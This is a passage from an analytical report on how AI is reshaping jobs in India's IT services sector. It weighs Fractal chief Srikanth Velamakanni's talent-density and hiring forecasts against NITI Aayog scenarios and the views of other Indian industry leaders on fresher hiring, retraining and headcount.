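| 25 projects with AI | 50 | 50 | 100 |
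| 40 projects with AI | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The numbers are invented, but any change that removes mostly junior work has this effect. At 25 projects, total employment is back to its original level and Nasscom could truthfully report a full recovery, but freshers still have 30 fewer jobs than the 80 they started with. They regain those jobs only at 40 projects, when the industry needs four times as many experienced engineers as before.

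Most of today's experienced staff began as freshers. Industry experts interviewed for CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) warned that the fall in graduate recruitment could cause a shortage of experienced workers later. Each firm has an incentive to let its competitors train beginners and then hire them once they have experience, but this works only as long as some competitors still train. If Velamakanni's forecast of demand is right, the shortage would be more serious, because the industry will need the largest number of experienced people a few years after it hired the fewest beginners.

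His case for density also assumes that AI helps strong developers more than average ones, or that small teams waste less time on coordination. Both are plausible. But if the tools simply multiplied everyone's output by ten, two average developers would still match one who is twice as good, and a firm could choose between them on price, as it does now. A tool that helps beginners most would make average graduates more attractive to employers, and Velamakanni's comparison covers only the "very good developer".

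Salaries offer some support for Velamakanni's case for fewer, better-qualified workers. Jhaver says that pay for freshers has stayed largely flat, while specialists in AI and cybersecurity earn more. Employers are evidently willing to pay for scarce skills, but this doesn't show that one specialist replaces ten ordinary programmers.

### Fractal's own recruitment

Until 2025 Fractal grew mostly by hiring, and its revenue per employee rose only slightly. That differs from the way of operating Velamakanni described in October. If its developers had become ten times as productive, Fractal would have needed far fewer new people or earned far more from the ones it had. However, that growth came before his remarks, and AI tools improved a great deal in the following year.

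Fractal's search for acquisitions is closer to his argument. In November 2026 Velamakanni told Reuters that the company was in active talks with 20 to 25 start-ups, according to VCCircle's *Fractal in talks with up to 25 AI startups for acquisitions* (2026). Its targets included healthcare companies and specialists in AI agents and AI engineering. One reason he gave for the acquisitions was access to good engineers. Fractal also wanted the start-ups' relationships with large cloud companies and leading AI developers.

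Fractal had evaluated about 800 acquisition targets in the previous 12 months. Velamakanni said the company would ideally spend between $50 million and $100 million on an acquisition but was open to deals of up to 10 billion rupees, more than its revenue for the September quarter. Earlier in November it had bought PricingOne, an analytics firm in Geneva, for 1.32 million Swiss francs.

Other companies are doing the same as Fractal. Crisil found that nearly half of all mergers and acquisitions by Indian IT and technology companies in the last two financial years involved AI or related technologies, and that buyers mostly wanted specialised talent and faster access to clients.

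Buying a start-up is a sound way for a company like Fractal to raise its talent density, because it gains an experienced team without years of training. But the deal only moves existing engineers from one employer to another, so it doesn't add jobs or raise talent density across the industry. Graduates without experience benefit only if the enlarged company later recruits more beginners.

### Retraining

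Velamakanni proposes education for those who lack the new skills. He told PTI in April that Nasscom would seek policy support for an AI-led curriculum. This may help future students, but if a four-year engineering course adopts the curriculum in 2027, the first students to complete it will graduate in 2031. People already in the industry, and those who graduated into the slowdown, need something quicker.

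Nasscom says that more than two million people in the industry, about a third of the workforce, have received AI training. In February it put the number with advanced skills at 200,000–300,000. In June it put the number at 100,000–200,000, according to Prokerala's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). The June statement referred to technology services, which may explain the lower number, but its figure for basic training was the same two million, so the advanced figure is probably a loose estimate.

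The staffing firm Xpheno counts far fewer AI workers than Nasscom. It estimates that only 18,000–20,000 professionals in India have some exposure to AI, of whom about 5,000 are core AI engineers (Panda, 2026, *India's AI talent gap*). A staffing firm benefits when employers think talent is scarce, and Nasscom benefits when clients think it is plentiful, but a hundredfold difference must come mostly from definitions. Nasscom may count people as trained if they have taken a course on using an AI assistant, even if they can't build an AI system.

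Such a course can still be useful. In February Velamakanni said there was "no chance of winning any project without AI in it" (Jacob, 2026, *AI Dampens Tech Hiring In India, 2.3% Growth in FY26 vs FY25*). If so, ordinary programmers and testers need AI skills just to keep their present jobs. Helping them do so is a reasonable purpose for mass training, but a more modest one than moving people into new roles.

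The evidence for such moves is thin. Nasscom's totals measure how many people have been trained, not how many then changed roles, earned more or kept their jobs longer than untrained colleagues. A rough calculation from revenue suggests that the new roles are still few. At the industry's average revenue of $52,900 per employee, the $10–12 billion it earned from AI services in FY26 would support about 190,000 to 230,000 people, roughly a tenth of those trained. AI work probably brings in more revenue per person than average, so the true number is probably lower.

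Nasscom's requests to the government suggest that courses are not enough. In its proposals for the 2027–28 budget, published in November 2026, it asked for a three-year scheme to help technology companies develop AI services and retrain staff. Training would include supervised work on real projects, so that existing employees could move into new roles and new entrants could gain experience, according to Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026). Employers still see a fresher who has passed a course but never worked for a client as a beginner, so the scheme addresses the right problem.

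The scheme would also shift part of the cost of retraining to taxpayers. Nasscom argues that companies have to pay for retraining before their new business models earn anything, and that smaller suppliers struggle to release staff from client work, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth* (2026). Velamakanni's "serial expert", who retrains every two or three years, would face the same difficulty each time.

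Indian companies can claim a tax incentive for additional employees who earn up to 25,000 rupees a month, about $270. Nasscom also wants to raise this ceiling to 100,000 rupees, which it says would extend the incentive to entry-level jobs in technology services. The change would make new graduates cheaper to employ, and some firms might hire more of them. Others would claim the incentive for graduates they had planned to hire anyway, and firms with too little work for their current staff would have no reason to hire more even with the incentive.

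## How his views compare with those of other Indian industry leaders

### Two scenarios for 2031

In October 2025 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published two scenarios for the country's technology workforce. They are a useful benchmark for the predictions of Velamakanni and other industry leaders. In its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, NITI Aayog estimates that the workforce was 7.5–8 million in 2023 and could fall to 6 million or rise to 10 million by 2031. Customer service, which it counts separately, could go from 2–2.5 million to either 1.8 million or 3.1 million. The technology figures include technology staff in other industries, so they aren't comparable with Nasscom's six million.

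The roadmap's foreword describes the choice as losing 1.5 million jobs or creating up to 4 million. The loss matches a fall from 7.5 million to 6 million, but a rise from 7.5–8 million to 10 million would add only 2–2.5 million jobs. The 4 million figure probably comes from the difference between the two scenarios, 10 million and 6 million jobs.

Across its scenarios, NITI Aayog expects IT services revenue to grow by 3–9 per cent a year and the price clients pay per full-time worker to rise by 5–8 per cent a year as AI and better skills make each worker more productive. Headcount grows only if revenue grows faster than that price.

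| Revenue growth per year | Headcount if price per worker rises 5% | Headcount if it rises 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −1.9% | −4.6% |
| 6% | +1.0% | −1.9% |
| 9% | +3.8% | +0.9% |

Over eight years, a fall to 6 million and a rise to 10 million would each be a change of about 3 per cent a year.

According to the roadmap, AI productivity, competition from AI-based firms in the clients' own countries and political or economic instability push towards the lower number. New uses for technology, new kinds of jobs and the growth of global capability centres push towards the higher one. NITI Aayog argues that India's own choices will decide the outcome and proposes a national mission to teach AI in schools, retrain workers and attract foreign specialists. But training only affects India's supply of workers. Clients, mostly in America and Europe, decide how much work to order, so India could carry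 out the whole programme and still get 3 per cent growth.

Velamakanni's forecast of a recovery in hiring assumes the higher scenario, but with a much larger productivity gain. The roadmap puts AI's productivity gain across software development at 10–20 per cent, or 50–60 per cent for simple applications, based on more than 35 client pilots observed by the consultancy BCG. Velamakanni talks about compressing the work tenfold. AI tools have improved a great deal since those pilots, so the true gain is probably now closer to his figure. But even if revenue per worker rose 8 per cent a year, it would be only about 85 per cent higher after eight years. If each project took a tenth of the hours and demand grew only as NITI Aayog expects, India would lose far more than 1.5 million jobs.

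BCG and Nasscom were NITI Aayog's partners on the roadmap, so it is not a fully independent check on what Nasscom's leaders say.

### Will AI reduce demand for IT services?

Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, has been the firmest in denying that AI will put an end to IT services. In early 2026, Indian IT shares fell after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a tool meant to automate work in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Raj's *‘Concerns wrong’* quotes him as telling The Economic Times that fears such tools "will eliminate technology services are strongly wrong". Nasscom called the fears "misplaced" in a statement on 5 February, according to The Week's *AI tools to redefine India's tech services sector Nasscom* (2026).

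Nambiar argues that large companies have complicated systems, scattered data and strict regulators, and need someone who knows all three to make AI work. He told Business Standard that AI can't copy this "deep enterprise context", according to Vision IAS's *AI can't copy deep enterprise context* (2026). He wants suppliers to become "AI orchestration partners", firms that connect and supervise a client's AI tools.

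Nambiar was rejecting an extreme claim, though, so he and the analysts Raj mentions could both be right. The analysts expected AI tools to take about 2 percentage points off annual revenue growth for a few years. In an industry growing at 6 per cent, that would cut growth by a third without eliminating anything.

Nambiar (2026), in *Make India the HQ of global infotech calls*, writes that AI "will not shrink the demand for software; it will multiply it." Velamakanni also expects demand to grow, but for a different reason. He expects clients to order more because technology gets cheaper, whereas Nambiar expects them to need help because AI is hard to install. Better AI strengthens Velamakanni's argument but may weaken Nambiar's, since a tool that can explore and document a bank's old code by itself already supplies some of the context that Nambiar says AI lacks.

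Mohit Joshi, chief executive of the IT services firm Tech Mahindra, combines the two arguments. In March he said that "the demand for human labor will not go away" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *An AI jobs apocalypse?*). Joshi expects companies to spend three to five years modernising and simplifying their systems, and longer on their data. After that, "in the best case", organisations will become more complex again and faster economic growth will create more opportunities.

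The first part of this forecast is more convincing, because the old systems exist and somebody has to replace them. The second part depends on AI delivering everything its supporters hope for. Ahmed supports Joshi by citing the Millennium Bug, the date fault that companies spent heavily to fix before 2000. Technology spending kept rising afterwards, although many had expected it to fall. This is a fair reason not to assume that demand ends with a project, but the Millennium Bug, unlike AI, didn't make programmers several times faster.

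C. Vijayakumar of HCLTech expects part of the market to shrink. Kashish, who compiles executives' remarks for the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, quotes him from the earnings call for the March 2026 quarter. Vijayakumar said that AI could disrupt 40 per cent of the industry, and that this part could shrink by 3–5 per cent a year for a few years. For HCLTech, he put the loss at 2–3 per cent of its portfolio, which implies that about 60–67 per cent of its business is exposed. He also estimated that a contract once worth $100 million might now bring in $80 million.

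The industry as a whole could still grow if these figures are right. If 40 per cent of it shrinks by 4 per cent a year, the other 60 per cent has to grow by only 2.7 per cent to keep total revenue level. For total revenue to grow by 9 per cent, the top of NITI Aayog's range, that 60 per cent would have to grow by nearly 18 per cent. Vijayakumar and Velamakanni agree that one part of the market is shrinking while another expands, and differ mainly on how fast the second part can grow.

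Infosys's results don't yet support Velamakanni's answer. Its chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said on the call for the same quarter that most of the year's growth had come from pricing "because the volumes have been softer". If Velamakanni is right, prices should fall and volumes should rise. This is one company in a weak year, but evidence of this kind could settle a factual disagreement.

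### Will jobs grow with revenue?

On HCLTech's call for the September 2025 quarter, Vijayakumar said that revenue had grown by 4–5 per cent over the last couple of years and "our headcount has not grown", as Kashish reports. One quarter earlier, he had said that productivity improvements had "released" a good number of people, and that not all of them could easily move to other work because automation was taking over some entry-level tasks.

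Velamakanni cited TCS's growth in the last quarter as a hopeful sign, but the company's headcount fell from 607,979 to 584,519 over the whole of FY26, according to The Star's *The end of ‘easy’ IT jobs?* (2026), even though it hired 44,000 freshers. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, called the industry's correction "structural – not cyclical" and attributed it to AI, weak client spending and the move away from older services.

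Other firms are still growing. Infosys added about 13,000 people in the first three quarters of FY26, and its chief executive, Salil Parekh, expected to keep adding. Coforge, a smaller supplier, increased revenue by roughly 30 per cent and its employee costs by about 20 per cent. Coforge supports Velamakanni's view best, since its results suggest that a firm can use less labour per rupee of revenue and still need more staff if it grows fast enough. But a firm can grow by taking contracts from its competitors, which does not increase employment across the industry.

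Nambiar counts jobs across the whole industry. Padmanabhan (2026), in *AI is now the 'foundational operating system'*, quotes him as saying in April that it "continues to be a net employment generator". He expects new jobs to come from start-ups, global capability centres, IT services firms and companies built around AI. Vijayakumar was talking about one supplier, so the two views don't conflict. Nambiar's count is more relevant to Indian workers, while Vijayakumar's is more relevant to the suppliers' business model.

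Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of HCL Technologies, argued on X that a US immigration decision would push more advanced work to India, where technology allows "smaller teams" to take responsibility for it. In October 2026 the US government had suspended several large IT firms from a programme for sponsoring foreign staff for permanent residence. Nayar expected opportunities in product engineering, cybersecurity and eventually products that Indian firms own. But he warned that AI may weaken the link between business growth and employment, according to Free Press Journal's *'Fewer Indian Workers In The US, More American Tech Moving To India'* (2026).

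Nayar had raised another concern in February, when he warned at the AI Impact Summit that IT companies might put profit before job creation (Halder, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). This is a serious problem for Velamakanni's forecast, which depends on suppliers passing their savings on to clients.

The bleakest forecast comes from Ganesh Natarajan, chair of GTT Data Solutions and a former chief executive of the IT firms Zensar and Aptech. In 2025 he said the industry was growing by 10 per cent, but he expected a net reduction in staff at all large IT services firms. He predicted that firms might lay off 25–30 per cent of their staff, retrain 60–70 per cent and hire AI specialists equal to another 8–10 per cent, according to People Matters' *Workforce reduction across large IT services cos expected*. A firm with 100 employees would end up with 78 to 85. At that rate, the large suppliers, which employ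 roughly two million people, would lose 300,000 to 440,000 jobs.

Natarajan gave no date for these cuts, and only part of his forecast has come true so far. In FY26, TCS's headcount fell by just under 4 per cent, HCLTech's stayed level and Infosys's grew. His growth figure was well above Nasscom's 6.1 per cent for FY26. Using the lower figure doesn't weaken his warning, because slower growth makes job losses more likely.

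Natarajan also disputes the premise of NITI Aayog's roadmap, which says that India has only half the AI talent its employers want. He expects "a crisis of not enough jobs for the available talent". These claims can both be true if AI specialists are scarce and ordinary programmers are plentiful. But if Natarajan is right about ordinary programmers, many of them will retrain and still not find jobs.

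Joshi disagrees with Natarajan mostly about timing. He told Ahmed that productivity gains "will not result in immediate headcount impacts" because there is so much modernisation to do, which doesn't address what happens once that work is finished. Vijayakumar and Nayar accept that revenue can grow, which raises a different problem for Velamakanni. He promises that employment will follow, but that requires revenue to grow faster than productivity, and HCLTech's growth of 4–5 per cent was not enough.

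### What happens to freshers?

Nambiar was much less reassuring about graduates than he had been about the industry. In a November 2026 interview with Nikkei Asia, he warned that they may find it harder to get into technology as AI takes over basic programming and software testing. IT之家's *印度IT行业领袖警告：AI或致应届毕业生更难进入科技行业* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, adds that he thought the difficulty might last until India's software exporters had adapted.

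Ten days later Rajesh Varrier, chairman of Cognizant India, was more hopeful. He said entry-level work has a future if companies create the right roles and teach the right skills, according to Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026). Cognizant, a large American IT services company, had announced in September that it would hire 1,500 graduates and create a 15,000-person "job family", according to Stan's *Cognizant AI research puts $4.5tn on US job exposure* (2026). That is far fewer graduates than the 19,000 by which TCS planned to cut fresher hiring in FY27, though the 1,500 may not be Cognizant's full graduate intake.

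Nambiar was talking about how many graduates will be hired, and Varrier about what those hired will do. A study described in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Takes On More Than a Third of Entry-Level Work in India* (2026) supports both. It found that entry-level roles were shifting from carrying out tasks to working alongside AI. But if AI does more than a third of the work, employers need fewer than two thirds as many freshers to get the same amount done, unless they give them something else to do.

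NITI Aayog illustrates the difficulty with Rekha, a junior software tester in Pune. She designs and runs tests, manages test data and repeats old tests after each change, all of which AI can do. Testers will still analyse requirements and look for unusual cases that might break the software, but juniors rarely get that work. So the occupation changes, as Varrier says, but juniors lose the work through which they usually enter it. In its roadmap, NITI Aayog expects AI to help juniors learn faster, which would solve the problem only if employers let them start on work now reserved for experienced staff.

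Joshi's forecast gives them little incentive to do so. He expects IT firms to replace the pyramid with "a bulging middle", and people with five to ten years' experience to become more valuable. In 2033, most people with that much experience will be graduates whom firms hired during the slowdown of 2023 to 2028.

Narayana Murthy, the founder of Infosys, doubts that entry-level hiring will soon return to its old level. In December 2026 he told students at IIT Gandhinagar, an engineering institute, that AI was taking over the routine coding, testing and documentation that used to employ thousands of young engineers, according to Oneindia's *AI To Hit India's IT Fresher Jobs?* (2026). Velamakanni had said in April that the fall in entry-level hiring would resolve itself in a couple of years. Murthy gave no date for a recovery, and Nambiar did not say how long the period of adaptation would last,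 so the three forecasts may differ less than they seem to. Even a few years' difference would matter, though, to someone graduating in 2027.

Velamakanni and Nambiar also disagree about which workers gain most from AI. Velamakanni argues for talent density on the grounds that very good developers become ten or a hundred times as productive. In an undated interview with DT Next, Nambiar called generative AI a great equaliser that brings larger benefits where human capabilities are lower. If Nambiar is right, firms have a reason to hire beginners again.
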